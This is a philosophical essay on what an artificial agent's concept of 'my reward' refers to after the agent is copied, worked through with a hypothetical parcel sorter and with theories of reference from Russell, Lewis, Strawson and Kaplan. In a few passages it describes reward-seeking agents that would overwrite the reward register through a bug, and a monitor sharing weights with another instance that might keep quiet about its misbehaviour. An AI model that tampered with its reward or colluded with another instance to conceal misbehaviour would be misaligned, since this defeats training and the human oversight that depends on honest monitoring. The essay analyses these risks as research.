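# What "my reward" refers to inside an artificial agent that has been copied

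## The question: one concept of reward, several reward signals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving it a number, the reward, after it acts, and making actions that brought high rewards more likely. A program trained this way may come to have a concept of its own reward, much as an employee has a concept of her own salary. If someone then copies the program, there are several rewards where there used to be one, and it is unclear which of them the concept refers to. The problem involves both computer science and the philosophy of language, which has long studied how a word or thought comes to be about one thing and not another.

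People routinely copy software agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often already an ensemble of instances built on several models. This concerns them because when an AI causes harm, a court has to know which AI did it. *The Artificial Self* argues that because people can copy an AI without its knowledge, AIs face different strategic choices from humans even when they pursue the same goals.

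### Reward, return and the register

A reinforcement learner works in steps. At each step it receives some information about its surroundings, picks an action and gets a reward, always a single number. Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less, and this sum is the return:

G = r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + ...

Here r1 is the next reward, r2 the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives two reasons to discount rewards. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward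 of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

Future rewards are not yet there to be seen, so many learners keep a value estimate, an internal prediction of the return from the present situation. The return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later. A learner can therefore correct its prediction after a single step, without waiting for the end, by computing an error:

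error = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

V is the value estimate. If the error is positive, things went better than predicted, and the estimate for the earlier situation goes up. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese. The cheese brings a reward of 1, which raises the estimate for the sound, so the sound then predicts something good.

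These formulas contain no symbol for the place that holds r. In a real machine, some process has to compute r and store it somewhere. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) points out that a physical system computes the reward, and that this system is a modifiable part of the world. The grader is the process that judges an output and produces the reward. The reward register is the physical or software location that stores the reward. Training code reads the register and changes the program's weights, the numerical settings that determine how it behaves. With only one agent and one register, it is clear whose reward r is.

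### Being shaped by reward and thinking about it

An agent can learn from reward for a long time without ever thinking about reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) made this point when many people expected very capable learners to end up wanting reward itself. Turner wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. The button press strengthens the computations that led the AI to put the trash away, such as recognising trash and grabbing it, but it does not create thoughts about the button. Thoughts about reward could grow stronger in the same way, but only if the agent was already having them and they helped bring about the reward.

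The essay deals mainly with one family of algorithms, and Turner acknowledged that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. That gap matters more now than in 2022, because a language model has usually read a good deal about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) still draw the distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accepting that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process and lets its beliefs about that process guide what it does. They find that some current models meet this condition.

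The question of what "my reward" refers to arises only for agents that have a reward concept, meaning an internal state that the agent uses to think about or predict its own reward. The phrase "my reward" in quotation marks names this state, and the agent doesn't need to have English words for it. If a program has only good sorting habits, copying it produces two programs with good sorting habits, and neither has a reward concept whose referent could be in doubt.

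The concept need not be about the signal that trained it. De Font-Reaulx draws a comparison with eyesight, in which a signal from the retina updates the brain's representation of how far away an object is, but the representation is about the distance, not the retina. He proposes that reward signals in humans and other animals work the same way, as evidence about a quantity that the mind is trying to estimate. He treats whether anything in the world makes those estimates accurate as a separate question. Even someone who doubts the proposal can accept the distinction between what updates a representation and what the representation is about, which also applies to artificial agents.

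### A parcel sorter and three ways of copying it

A hypothetical program sorts parcels in a depot. A camera photographs each parcel, and the program sends it down one of several chutes. At the bottom, a grader (a label scanner) checks the destination and writes 1 into register A if the chute was right or 0 if it was wrong. Training code reads register A after every parcel. Some months later, the program sorts well and has also acquired a concept of reward. It predicts how much reward a busy evening will bring, plans accordingly, and forms beliefs such as "my reward for the last parcel was 1". Every reward it has received has come through register A.

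Business grows, and the owner copies the program. There are three ways to do it.

**Copy beside the original.** The original stays at its belt, connected to register A. A technician installs an exact copy at a new belt and connects it to register B. The copy starts with all the original's weights and stored records, including records of rewards that came through A, but nothing from A will reach it after that.

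**Split without an original.** The technician halts the original, wipes register A and starts two copies, one connected to register B and the other to register C. Neither copy has a better claim to be the program that learned the job.

**Shared weights.** The owner keeps one set of weights on a server and runs many instances of it at once, one for each belt. Each instance has its own stream of reward, and the training code uses all the streams to update the same weights.

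*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how two of these situations could come about by mistake. A network transfer that fails to delete the agent at the source leaves a copy beside the original. If an agent consists of coordinated components that each hold identical code, a lost connection turns them into separate agents, none of which has primacy. No original is halted in the paper's example, but the symmetry is the same. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes having the same weights from having the same reward. In a typical single-player task, all the actions within one episode (one attempt from start to finish) share their rewards. Actions in different episodes do not, even when the same model produces them and the same reward function scores them. Engineers can also give two instances a joint reward,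 for instance if their combined work solves a maths problem, but the parcel sorter's instances have separate reward streams.

Designers can, up to a point, settle by rule whose reward is whose. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that duplicates itself and sends the copies across risky bridges in a simulated grid, much as some wireless networks send the same packet several times. The costs of all copies are added together, but only the best copy's success counts. This rule changes which choices are good. In one example, a lone agent does better with a steady option whose average reward is 10 than with a highly variable one whose average is 5. With two copies, the expected best result is 22 if both take the variable option and 11 if both take the steady one.

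The rule still leaves the designers to choose what each copy receives. In Wolfe and colleagues' baseline version, a copy that reaches the goal gets nothing for it if another copy did better. Their own algorithm rewards every copy for learning to reach the goal, and takes the maximum only when it values a combination of actions. The same crossing can therefore earn a copy a success reward in one version and none in the other. These choices determine what reward each copy receives and what the training maximises, but not what a copy would be thinking about if it had a concept of reward. These simple agents, whose knowledge is a table of values, give no sign of having one.

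### The copy question and the level question

The copy question is which copy's reward "my reward" refers to. The level question, which arises even if the agent has never been copied, is whether "my reward" refers to success at the task, the grader's verdict, the number in the register or the change in the weights.

On a normal day the four occur together, so the agent's training may do little to distinguish them. They can differ when something goes wrong or training stops. A torn label can cause the scanner to mark a correctly sorted parcel as wrong. A software bug can write 0 to the register after the scanner has marked a parcel as right. If the technician pauses training for an afternoon, the register still shows 1s, but they don't change any weights.

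These differences would affect how an agent that cared about its reward behaved. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an agent that wants the reward actually used in the weight update to be high. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that value, it would do so even if the tests failed and the logged reward stayed low. The essay also distinguishes agents that want reward for the whole episode from agents that want the return on their current action. The two behave identically when training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, as is standard with language models, so you can't tell from behaviour in that training which kind an agent is.

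Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe a similar difficulty from the agent's side. Suppose people send a large reward to indicate that something about the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this conclusion. Cohen and colleagues call whatever the designers wanted the reward to stand for its "intended referent". The agent's own concept of reward, however, could stand for something the designers never intended.

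An answer to one question usually leaves the other open. If "my reward" refers to a number in a register, it could still be the number in register A or register B. If it refers to the original's reward, it could still be the verdict or the number. When the copy exists beside the original, four levels and two copies make eight candidates. But the questions are not fully independent. Suppose the grader scored the depot as a whole and wrote the same total into both registers. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this reward mirroring, where the agents have identical rewards calculated only from objective information that they share. The two registers would then record only one success. Similarly, all the instances that share weights have only one set of weights to change, though each stream contributes separately to the change. The question of which copy is meant arises most clearly for the number in the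 register, because the registers are plainly distinct objects.

### What a theory of reference has to deliver

A theory of reference is an account of which facts make a word or an internal state be about one thing, its referent, rather than another. For example, thousands of women are named Maria Silva, but when a colleague remarks that Maria Silva is off sick, the remark is about one of them. Philosophers have defended several answers to what makes it about her, including what the colleague believes about her, how the colleague picked up the name, and which interpretation makes best sense of everything the colleague says and does.

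Here we can treat a theory of reference as a procedure that takes the facts the theory counts as relevant and returns one referent, several candidates or none. We can apply different theories to the same parcel sorter, with the same wiring and history, and any difference in their results comes from which facts they use.

We also need to distinguish types from tokens. In the sentence "the dog chased the cat", the word "the" is one type with two tokens. Brcic and Yampolskiy apply this distinction to agents, treating the code as the type and each running instance as a token. It applies to concepts too. All copies of the parcel sorter share the concept "my reward" as a type, and each running copy has its own tokens of it. If a theory assigns a referent to the type, every copy is thinking about the same reward, but if it assigns a referent to each token, copies that are identical inside can be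 thinking about different rewards.

That last possibility is familiar from ordinary speech. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things, and their beliefs no longer match once "my country" is replaced with each country's name. Armstrong applies this to identical copies, whose decisions are the subject of his paper, and concludes that two selfish copies whose preference is "everything to me!" disagree about which outcomes are better.

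### Ignorance and indeterminacy

An agent can be unsure which copy it is and still have a concept of reward with a definite referent. After the split without an original, two copies start up with identical records, and neither can tell from those records whether it has register B or register C. Armstrong discusses a well-known puzzle with this structure. A fair coin decides whether one person is created (heads) or two identical people are created in separate, identical rooms (tails), and a newly created person wonders how likely heads is. One school answers 1/2, arguing that she learns nothing new by waking up. Another answers 1/3, because it treats the three possible awakenings as equally likely and only one of them goes with heads. The two schools can disagree about the probability even if they agree on what her words refer to. A lost hiker who says "it is cold here" is talking about a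 definite place without knowing which place it is. A copy could likewise be thinking about register C without knowing that the register is labelled C.

An engineer who sees only the copy's choices at the belt might also be unable to tell which register it means by "my reward". The weights, the wiring or the records of training could still contain the answer.

Indeterminate reference is different from both. Suppose a shopkeeper has chatted for years with a customer called Sam, without noticing that "Sam" is a pair of twins who take turns to come in. A complete record of every visit and every thought the shopkeeper ever had might well contain nothing that favours one twin over the other. If so, no fact settles which twin the shopkeeper's "Sam" refers to. A label on its casing would end the copy's ignorance about itself, and better instruments might end the engineer's, but here there is nothing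 left to discover. Still, failing to find a referent is not evidence that there is none, unless one has looked at all the facts that could fix it.

### What depends on the answer

Whether the agent's beliefs about its reward are true depends on what "my reward" refers to. Suppose the copy is running beside the original and both programs have just handled a parcel. Register A shows 1 and register B shows 0. The new copy believes "my reward for the last parcel was 1". That belief is true if "my reward" refers to the value in register A and false if it refers to the value in register B. If no fact settles which one it refers to, it is hard to call the belief true or false.

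What "my reward" refers to also determines what would satisfy the agent's desires. Suppose the new copy wants its reward to be high, and the depot has one fast camera that would raise the score of whichever belt gets it. If "my reward" refers to register B, the copy's desire is better satisfied when its own belt gets the camera, but if it refers to register A, the camera should go to the original. What the copy actually does also depends on its beliefs, and a copy with a false belief about its wiring could work hard to raise the wrong register. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that when someone accidentally clones a self-interested agent, neither clone can perfectly control the other, because each wants the same scarce resource for itself. They call an agent self-interested when all the information that enters its reward calculation comes from within its own embodiment. Because this definition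 is about wiring, applying the argument to an agent that acts on a reward concept requires the extra premise that the new copy's concept refers to the reward signal it is now wired to.

A similar premise lies behind some forecasts about safety. Companies may use one instance of a model to monitor another instance with the same weights. Redwood Research expects that a monitor seeking reward on its own episode would probably report the other instance's misbehaviour, since it gains nothing by risking a low score to protect that instance. This holds if the monitor's "my reward" refers to its own reward stream. A monitor whose concept covered the rewards of every instance with its weights might have a reason to keep quiet. Redwood Research also sees "genuine ambiguity" in how a reward-seeking model will behave once it is at work in a setting where its picture of the world includes no reward. A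 related ambiguity concerns reference rather than behaviour. If "my reward" only ever referred to register A, and the technician has wiped register A, it is not obvious that anything could still satisfy the agent's desire for reward.

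## Descriptions: when two registers fit, or none does

You can think about someone you have never met by describing her. A thought about the head of the tax office is about whoever runs it. Descriptivism extends this to names and concepts in general. According to the 2019 entry on reference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, descriptivists hold that a name refers when the descriptions that go with it single out one object. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave the view its classic form. In 1958 John Searle loosened it by tying each name to a cluster of descriptions. The name refers to whatever fits enough of them, so a historian who has one fact about Aristotle wrong can still be thinking about him.

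Descriptivism can be treated as a procedure that takes the descriptions an agent connects with a concept, along with the facts about what fits them, and returns the one thing that fits. The procedure needs an agent that has descriptions, and these can be hard to find in a trained network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that scores its customers' credit with a neural network. The bank can show a customer every number the network computes, but it can't tell her what a number from a middle layer means. The parcel sorter is hypothetical, so we can stipulate that it describes its reward as "the register that rises when this program sorts well".

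### Russell's analysis with two registers

Russell held that a sentence of the form "the F is G" means that there is one and only one F, and it is G. In symbols:

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

On Russell's analysis, "the F is G" means that exactly one thing is F, and that thing is G. For the parcel sorter, F is "register that rises when this program sorts well" and G is "showed 1 after the last parcel". Here "this program" means the type, which is any program with this code and these weights. If it meant the particular running copy that has the thought, the description would contain an indexical, which needs a theory of its own.

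Before anyone copies the program, only register A is F. The belief "my reward for the last parcel was 1" is then true if A showed 1 and false if it showed 0. Once a copy is running beside the original, register B is F as well, so the middle part of the formula is false, and the whole formula is false whatever the registers show. Even if both programs sorted their last parcel correctly and each register shows 1, the belief is false in both programs, and so is the belief "my reward for the last parcel was 0".

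P. F. Strawson attacked this analysis in 1950. He focused on descriptions that nothing fits, as in "the king of France is bald". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains that, on his view, a listener would often reply with something like "what do you mean?" rather than "that's false". The speaker presupposes that France has a king, and if it doesn't, the remark may be neither true nor false. Strawson paid less attention to descriptions that fit too many things, but the same treatment could apply to them. The sorter's belief would presuppose that there is only one such register, and with two it would be neither true nor false. This seems to describe the sorter's predicament better than Russell's analysis does, but it still doesn't give the concept a referent.

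### Lewis's change of mind

David Lewis developed a version of descriptivism for the terms that scientific theories introduce. It suits a reward concept well, because an agent may have a small theory that its reward rises after good sorting, is read by the training code, and is high on busy evenings. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis compares such a theory to a detective's story about three unknown people, X, Y and Z. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did everything the story attributes to X, Y and Z, they realise the story. If no other trio did, X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

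Lewis had already considered theories with no realisation, or several, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He held that if nothing realises a theory, its terms name nothing, as with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He held that the terms also name nothing if several sets of things realise the theory, because any choice between them seemed arbitrary, and we don't seem to make an arbitrary choice when we understand the terms of a true theory. He thought this strict rule was acceptable because scientists can reasonably hope that a good theory has only one realisation. But he conceded that if multiple realisation were inevitable, we couldn't reasonably treat every theory with several realisations as a failure.

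That hope is not reasonable for a program that anyone can copy, since a technician can produce a second realisation with one command. The strict rule also has an odd consequence for the original. Its concept of reward stops referring to anything because somebody has installed a copy at the other end of the depot, even though the original is still at its belt with the same wiring and the same thoughts.

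Lewis (1984) gave a different answer in *Putnam's Paradox*. He held that if two candidates fit a new term perfectly, the term refers equally to both, and its reference is indeterminate. He called this indeterminacy moderate because the rival interpretations have much in common. One of his examples, taken from Hartry Field, was "mass" as Newton used it. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis explicitly but cautiously withdrew the older view. He thought it might be better, "sometimes or always", to call such a term ambiguous, and he leaned the same way about "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons.

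The change makes a practical difference if we count a belief as true when it is true of every candidate and false when it is false of every candidate. "My reward for the last parcel was 1" is then true when both registers show 1, false when both show 0, and unsettled only when they differ. If each program sorts 95% of its parcels correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the registers agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Most of the sorter's beliefs about its last reward would therefore have a definite truth value even though the concept has no definite referent. The indeterminacy is a bigger problem for the sorter's desires, because the right decision about the fast camera still depends on which candidate is meant, and the description favours neither. The effect on the original is milder than before, but it is still strange that a technician can make the original's concept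 indeterminate without touching the original.

### Reduplication and Black's two spheres

In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson argued that length alone can't guarantee that a description fits only one thing, so a longer description of a register might still fit two. We can point at a thing in view, but we need a description to pick out something out of view. However long that description is, another part of the universe might contain something that fits it just as well. Strawson called this possibility massive reduplication. *Transcendental response* (2022), a teaching handout on the argument, uses the composer Mahler as an example. I may describe him as an Austrian composer who wrote the Sixth Symphony, married Alma and died in 1911, but I can't rule out that someone on Jupiter fits all of this too. If I instead describe him as the composer of the music now playing, the description doesn't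 fit a double on Jupiter, because the double didn't write the music I am hearing. Strawson concluded that descriptions must in the end connect their objects to something the speaker perceives, through relations of space and time.

A descriptivist can reply that merely possible doubles don't matter. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* distinguishes the claim that a theory in fact has only one realisation from the stronger claim, which Lewis didn't make, that it could not have several. If nobody on Jupiter fits the description of Mahler, the description fits one man, and the thought is about him. Strawson can still ask what entitles us to be so sure that nobody there fits it. This dispute hardly matters for the parcel sorter, because its double is real and works in the same building.

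Max Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952) presents the extreme case in a dialogue about whether two things could have all their properties in common. One speaker imagines a universe that contains only two iron spheres, each a mile in diameter and alike in every way. Any description that fits one also fits the other, including descriptions of its surroundings such as "two miles from an iron sphere". The other speaker wants to call one of the spheres "a" but can't say which one he means. To name a spider in a garden, you have to catch one or describe it uniquely. A traveller who arrived in the universe could name the spheres Castor and Pollux, but only because the arrival would break the symmetry.

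Black then adds people. Everything that happens on one side of a central point also happens on the other, so there are two battles of Waterloo and two Napoleons who surrender at the same moment. A mirror-image universe wouldn't work, because the two Napoleons would have their hearts on opposite sides of their bodies. Unlike the spheres, the Napoleons have thoughts, so we can ask what each one's thoughts are about.

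Some philosophers deny that such a universe contains two of anything. In *Back to Black*, Calosi and Varzi continue the dialogue with a speaker who holds that there is one sphere in two places at once. If the same were true of registers, the description would fit only one. But the depot's registers can hold different numbers at the same moment, and a technician can unplug one and leave the other running, so it is much more natural to count two.

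### What symmetry rules out

Black's universe allows an exact statement of what descriptions can't do. Suppose it contains the two copies that start up after the original halts, one connected to register B and the other to register C. Let s be the map that takes each thing to its duplicate, so that s(B) = C and s(C) = B, and likewise for the belts, the copies and their individual thoughts. A relation is qualitative if we can express it without naming or pointing to any particular thing. "Is heavier than" is qualitative, while "is two miles from Castor" is not. In a symmetrical universe, s preserves every qualitative relation R:

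R(x, y) holds exactly when R(s(x), s(y)) holds.

Now suppose that qualitative relations are enough to define reference. Some formula, perhaps a very long one, then holds between x and y exactly when x refers to y, and it consists only of qualitative relations joined by "not", "and" and "there is". The map preserves the relations, by assumption. If it preserves two conditions, it also preserves their negations and their combination. And it preserves any condition of the form "there is a z such that...", because every z has a duplicate and is itself the duplicate of something. It follows that s preserves the whole formula:

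x refers to y exactly when s(x) refers to s(y).

Let T be the type "my reward", which both copies share. Exchanging the copies doesn't change T, so s(T) = T. Substituting T for x and B for y shows that T refers to B exactly when it refers to C. T can therefore refer to both registers or to neither, but not to just one. It could also refer to something the exchange leaves unchanged, such as the pair of registers taken together. If the old register A belongs to the copies' shared past and the exchange leaves it unchanged, T could refer to A.

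The result is different for tokens. Let t₁ be a thought in the copy at B and t₂ the matching thought in the copy at C, so that s(t₁) = t₂. Then t₁ refers to B exactly when t₂ refers to C, so each token can refer to its own copy's register. Symmetry also allows each to refer to the other copy's register, so something else has to exclude this. One rule that would do so is "a token refers to the register connected to the machine in which it occurs". This rule is entirely qualitative, but it can distinguish B from C because it starts from a particular token and picks out the register that stands in a certain relation to it. A general description such as "the register that rises when a program with these weights sorts well" states a condition on registers alone, and B meets that condition exactly when C does.

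The argument applies to any theory that defines reference in qualitative terms, whether or not the theory uses descriptions. It doesn't apply to the level question of whether "my reward" refers to the number in the register or to the scanner's verdict. The verdict causes the number and not the reverse, so exchanging them would change at least one qualitative relation. A general description such as "the number that the training code reads" can therefore pick out the number rather than the verdict, even though it can't pick out register B rather than register C. An agent whose only description is "what goes up when parcels reach the right chute" has no way to distinguish the number from the verdict.

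### How far real copies escape

A real depot isn't symmetrical. One belt is nearer the door, one camera is dustier, and the first two parcels are different sizes. No mapping swaps the copies while preserving every qualitative relation, so some general description fits B and not C. In Black's dialogue, one speaker brings up the moment when the twins begin to behave differently, and the other objects that this changes the universe they were discussing. Real copies begin to differ almost as soon as they start work, so they no longer fit Black's symmetrical case.

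Descriptivism can use only the descriptions the agent actually has, and at the moment of copying both programs have the same ones. If those descriptions are general, the same things fit them no matter which program is thinking. Both programs' concepts therefore refer to the same register or to none, so the programs can't each be thinking about their own. This conclusion doesn't depend on symmetry. As long as the descriptions match and remain general, it holds even when the copy runs beside the original and A has months of use behind it while B is new.

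The first parcel can end this ambiguity. The copy at B might store a photograph of the parcel with the description "the register that went to 1 after a parcel that looked like this". A photograph with millions of pixels almost certainly matches only one parcel at one belt. If the new description becomes part of the copy's reward concept, the concept can refer to B from then on. But the photograph might also be stored in a log without affecting the concept. The two copies also need not diverge internally. If an engineer gives them the same recorded photographs and rewards and the same random numbers, they will go through the same states for as long as the recording lasts.

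### Serial numbers and other inherited details

Suppose the program's records include the serial number of its register, 0417, and its location at the north belt. The original's description then fits only A, so installing a copy elsewhere no longer affects what the original is thinking about. But the copy inherits these records, so its description also fits only A. The copy's concept of its reward is now definite, but when it predicts that its reward will be high tonight, the prediction is about the original's register.

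Searle's clusters don't help here. Suppose the cluster has three descriptions: the register has serial number 0417, it is at the north belt, and it rises when a program with these weights sorts well. With the copy beside the original, A fits all three and B fits only the last, so B can't score higher than A however we weight them. After the split without an original, the wiped register A still has its number and its place, so it fits two descriptions, while B and C fit only the last. With equal weights, the concept refers to A, which no longer records anything. If the last description outweighs the other two together, B and C tie for first place, so no choice of weights picks out B alone.

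A descriptivist may answer that the serial number isn't part of the concept, but only something the program believes about its reward, and that the copy's belief is now false. This reply requires a distinction between the descriptions that fix the referent and beliefs that are merely about it. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, writes that nothing seems to decide which assumptions contribute to the definition of a theoretical term. He argues that this imprecision is real but harmless when it doesn't make reference indeterminate, as it normally doesn't. It is harmless for the sorter before the copying, because the register with number 0417 is also the register that rises after good sorting. After the copying, those two descriptions pick out different registers for the copy, so the referent of its concept depends on a distinction that the program never had to draw.

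The technician could avoid the problem by replacing 0417 in the copy's records with register B's number. This is easy to do, and it works if descriptivism is right. In that case, whoever edits the settings file also decides what the copy's thoughts about reward refer to.

### Descriptions that mention causes

Another repair, called causal descriptivism, puts a causal connection into the description itself. Lewis and Frederick Kroon both defended it. Lewis suggests that someone who knows no difference between beeches and elms except their names may still connect "beech" with a description like "the trees that are the causal source of my uses of the word 'beech'". On the causal theory associated with Saul Kripke, by contrast, a causal history can fix the referent even if the thinker has no description of it. Lewis preferred the descriptive version because he thought the causal theory works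 often but not always, and because causal descriptions combine easily with other kinds.

For the sorter, the description might be "the register whose readings cause thoughts of the type 'my reward'", but that fits both A and B. "The register whose readings caused this very thought" does better because it starts from a token, as the symmetry argument requires, though it also contains the word "this". But a thought can have more than one source. When the copy first starts up beside the original, its value estimate comes entirely from A. Suppose each new parcel moves the estimate one hundredth of the way towards the latest reward. After n parcels, the inherited part has a weight of 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 parcels and 5% after 300. If "my reward" meant the main source of the present estimate, its referent would switch from A to B at the 69th parcel.

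A more specific description can settle which register the concept refers to. "The register from which this concept was learned" always picks out A, whereas "the register that now corrects this estimate" picks out B once B starts making corrections. Lewis's formulation allows for either, since he says only that the source must be causal "in such-and-such way". But on a descriptive theory, the agent's own description has to specify the way. A program that has only ever had one register may never have distinguished between the register it learned from and the register it is learning from. If so, causal descriptivism leaves its concept with two candidates, just as the simpler description did.

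### When nothing fits

A description can also fit no register, as when a program leaves training and nobody computes a reward any more. Redwood Research finds a reward-seeker's behaviour ambiguous in this setting. A reward-seeker seeks "reward on the current episode", and Redwood's essay defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode can therefore be smaller than a transcript, for instance if the AI receives a separate reward for checking its own work, or it can span several transcripts whose combined results earn one reward. If there is no reward, the current action doesn't share reward with anything, so "reward on the current episode" refers to neither a reward nor, in this sense, an episode.

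Having no reward is different from having a reward of 0. If the scanner judges a parcel wrongly sorted and writes 0, the sorter's concept has a referent and its reward is low. If the technician has removed the scanner and the register, then on Russell's analysis "my reward is high" and "my reward is low" are both false. That doesn't make the concept meaningless. Sainsbury's *Names in free logical truth theory* discusses Gareth Evans's view that a name introduced by a description can be intelligible even if it has no bearer. An agent could keep making plans with an empty reward concept, much as chemists designed experiments to study phlogiston.

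Something else may come close to fitting, such as a customer's rating or a quality score that the depot logs but never uses for training. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis holds that a name can refer to something that fits its description imperfectly but well enough, and that it refers to nothing if nothing comes anywhere near fitting. The boundary is vague. He supposed it indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from phlogiston chemistry, refers to oxygen or to nothing. It could likewise be indeterminate whether a customer's rating is close enough to count as the sorter's reward.

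Redwood Research makes two predictions about how such an AI will behave. Developers may well do what it takes to make it behave reasonably, possibly by continuing to train it while it works, in which case there is a reward again. And even without further training, the AI may act as though it were still in training, by reasoning on the assumption that it might be. A small calculation shows why an empty concept could have this effect. Let p be the probability the agent gives to still being in training, r(a) the reward it would then expect from action a, and k the value it gives to any action if there is no reward. The value of a is then

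p × r(a) + (1 − p) × k

The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. As long as p is above 0 and doesn't depend on the choice of action, the agent ranks its options as it would if it were sure of being in training. If the agent assigns zero probability to being in training, its reward concept gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

These predictions depend on the agent's model of the world, but what its concept refers to depends on the world itself. If an agent expects a reward that doesn't exist, its concept refers to nothing but still guides its behavior. If developers secretly keep training an agent that expects no reward, its concept may refer to something the agent doesn't believe exists.

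### The three cases

The answers depend on what kind of description the program has. A "general" description here contains no names, serial numbers or indexicals.

| Description | Copy beside the original | Split without an original | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: whatever rises when a program with these weights sorts well | A and B both fit | B and C both fit | Every instance's reward stream fits |
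| With an inherited serial number | A, for both programs | A if a wiped register still counts, otherwise nothing | At most one stream, the same for all instances |
| Causal, starting from a particular thought | A for the original; A or B for the copy, depending on the causal link described | A or the copy's own register, depending on the causal link described | The instance's own stream, if the description is about what scores its present actions |

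When the original and its copy both exist, descriptivism can give the original's "my reward" a definite referent if its description includes a detail true only of register A. The copy inherits this description, so its "my reward" also refers to the original's reward until someone edits the copy's records or the copy forms a new description. If the shared description is general enough to fit both registers, "my reward" is indeterminate between A and B for both programs, or refers to nothing under Lewis's older rule.

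After a split that leaves no original, neither copy starts with a general description that could single out its own register. The details they inherited lead back to A, which the technician has wiped. Each copy can come to refer to its own register only through what it learns after the split or through a description that starts from its own thoughts.

When many instances share weights, the weights can't store a different serial number for each. An instance has to get its distinguishing detail while it is running, for example from an instruction that includes its belt number. Without such a detail, a general description can still fit exactly one thing if it describes the instances collectively. "The total reward used to update these weights" fits the pooled reward of all the instances, so an agent with that description would have a definite concept of reward that isn't about any one instance's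 stream.

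## Indexical rules: the reward of whoever is thinking

When two people each say "I am hungry", they use "I" with the same meaning but refer to different people. Philosophers call "I", "here", "today" and similar words indexicals, and *Demonstratives* (Kaplan 1977) gives the standard account of them. If a reward concept works like these words, every copy of the parcel sorter can think about its own register from the moment it starts up, which general descriptions couldn't make possible.

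### Character and content

Kaplan separates two kinds of meaning, character and content. A word's character is the rule, known to every competent speaker, that determines its content from the context, which includes who is speaking, where and when. Its content is what the word contributes to what the speaker says in that context. The character of "I" is the rule that each occurrence refers to the person who says or writes it. When Maria says "I", the content is just Maria. The description "the person speaking" identifies her but isn't part of what she says, so she can truly say "I might have been asleep now" without meaning that somebody might have been speaking while asleep.

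Once we have a content, we can ask what it picks out, or whether it is true, in the actual world or in some other possible situation. In short:

character: context → content

content: circumstances → referent or truth value

To apply this to a reward concept, we replace the speaker with the thinker:

In a context whose thinker is a, "my reward" refers to the reward delivered to a.

The context supplies the thinker, a, and the depot's wiring determines which register delivers a's reward. If the technician moves a program from register B to register D next week, its thoughts about "my reward" will then be about D, although neither the rule nor the thinker has changed. Kaplan also invented the word "dthat", which fixes the referent of a description. A program that thought "dthat register, the one that now delivers my reward" before the move would still be thinking about B afterward.

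### Identical copies, different registers

When the copy runs beside the original, the rule returns register A for the original's thoughts and register B for the copy's. In the split that leaves no original, it returns B for one copy and C for the other. Neither program needs a serial number or a first parcel to distinguish its register from the other's. Installing a copy doesn't change what "my reward" refers to in the original, since the original is still the thinker of its own thoughts.

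Kaplan describes a similar case with identical twins, also named Castor and Pollux. Scientists raise them in matching surroundings and adjust their brains whenever they begin to differ. Each twin sincerely says "My brother was born before I was". Only Castor is right, even though both twins are in the same psychological state.

Suppose instead that each twin's "I" referred to whoever fitted his picture of himself. The twins have the same picture, so they would both refer to the same person. If they were self-deceived and the picture fitted neither twin, they would both refer to some third person. Kaplan thinks this shows that "I" doesn't work through such pictures. The descriptive theory gives the same kind of result for the two copies that inherited serial number 0417, since their shared description picked out the old register A for both.

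False beliefs don't affect the rule either. Kaplan holds that a man who says "I" refers to himself even if he believes he is someone else. A new copy that believes it is the original will be wrong about many things, including the number of its register, but its "my reward" still refers to the reward at B.

### Lewis and Perry on self-locating thought

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, reaches a similar result by changing the objects of belief. Many philosophers took these to be propositions, which Lewis understood as sets of possible worlds. He imagines two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every true proposition, this missing knowledge cannot be knowledge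 of a proposition. Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Even to believe that glue behaves a certain way is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

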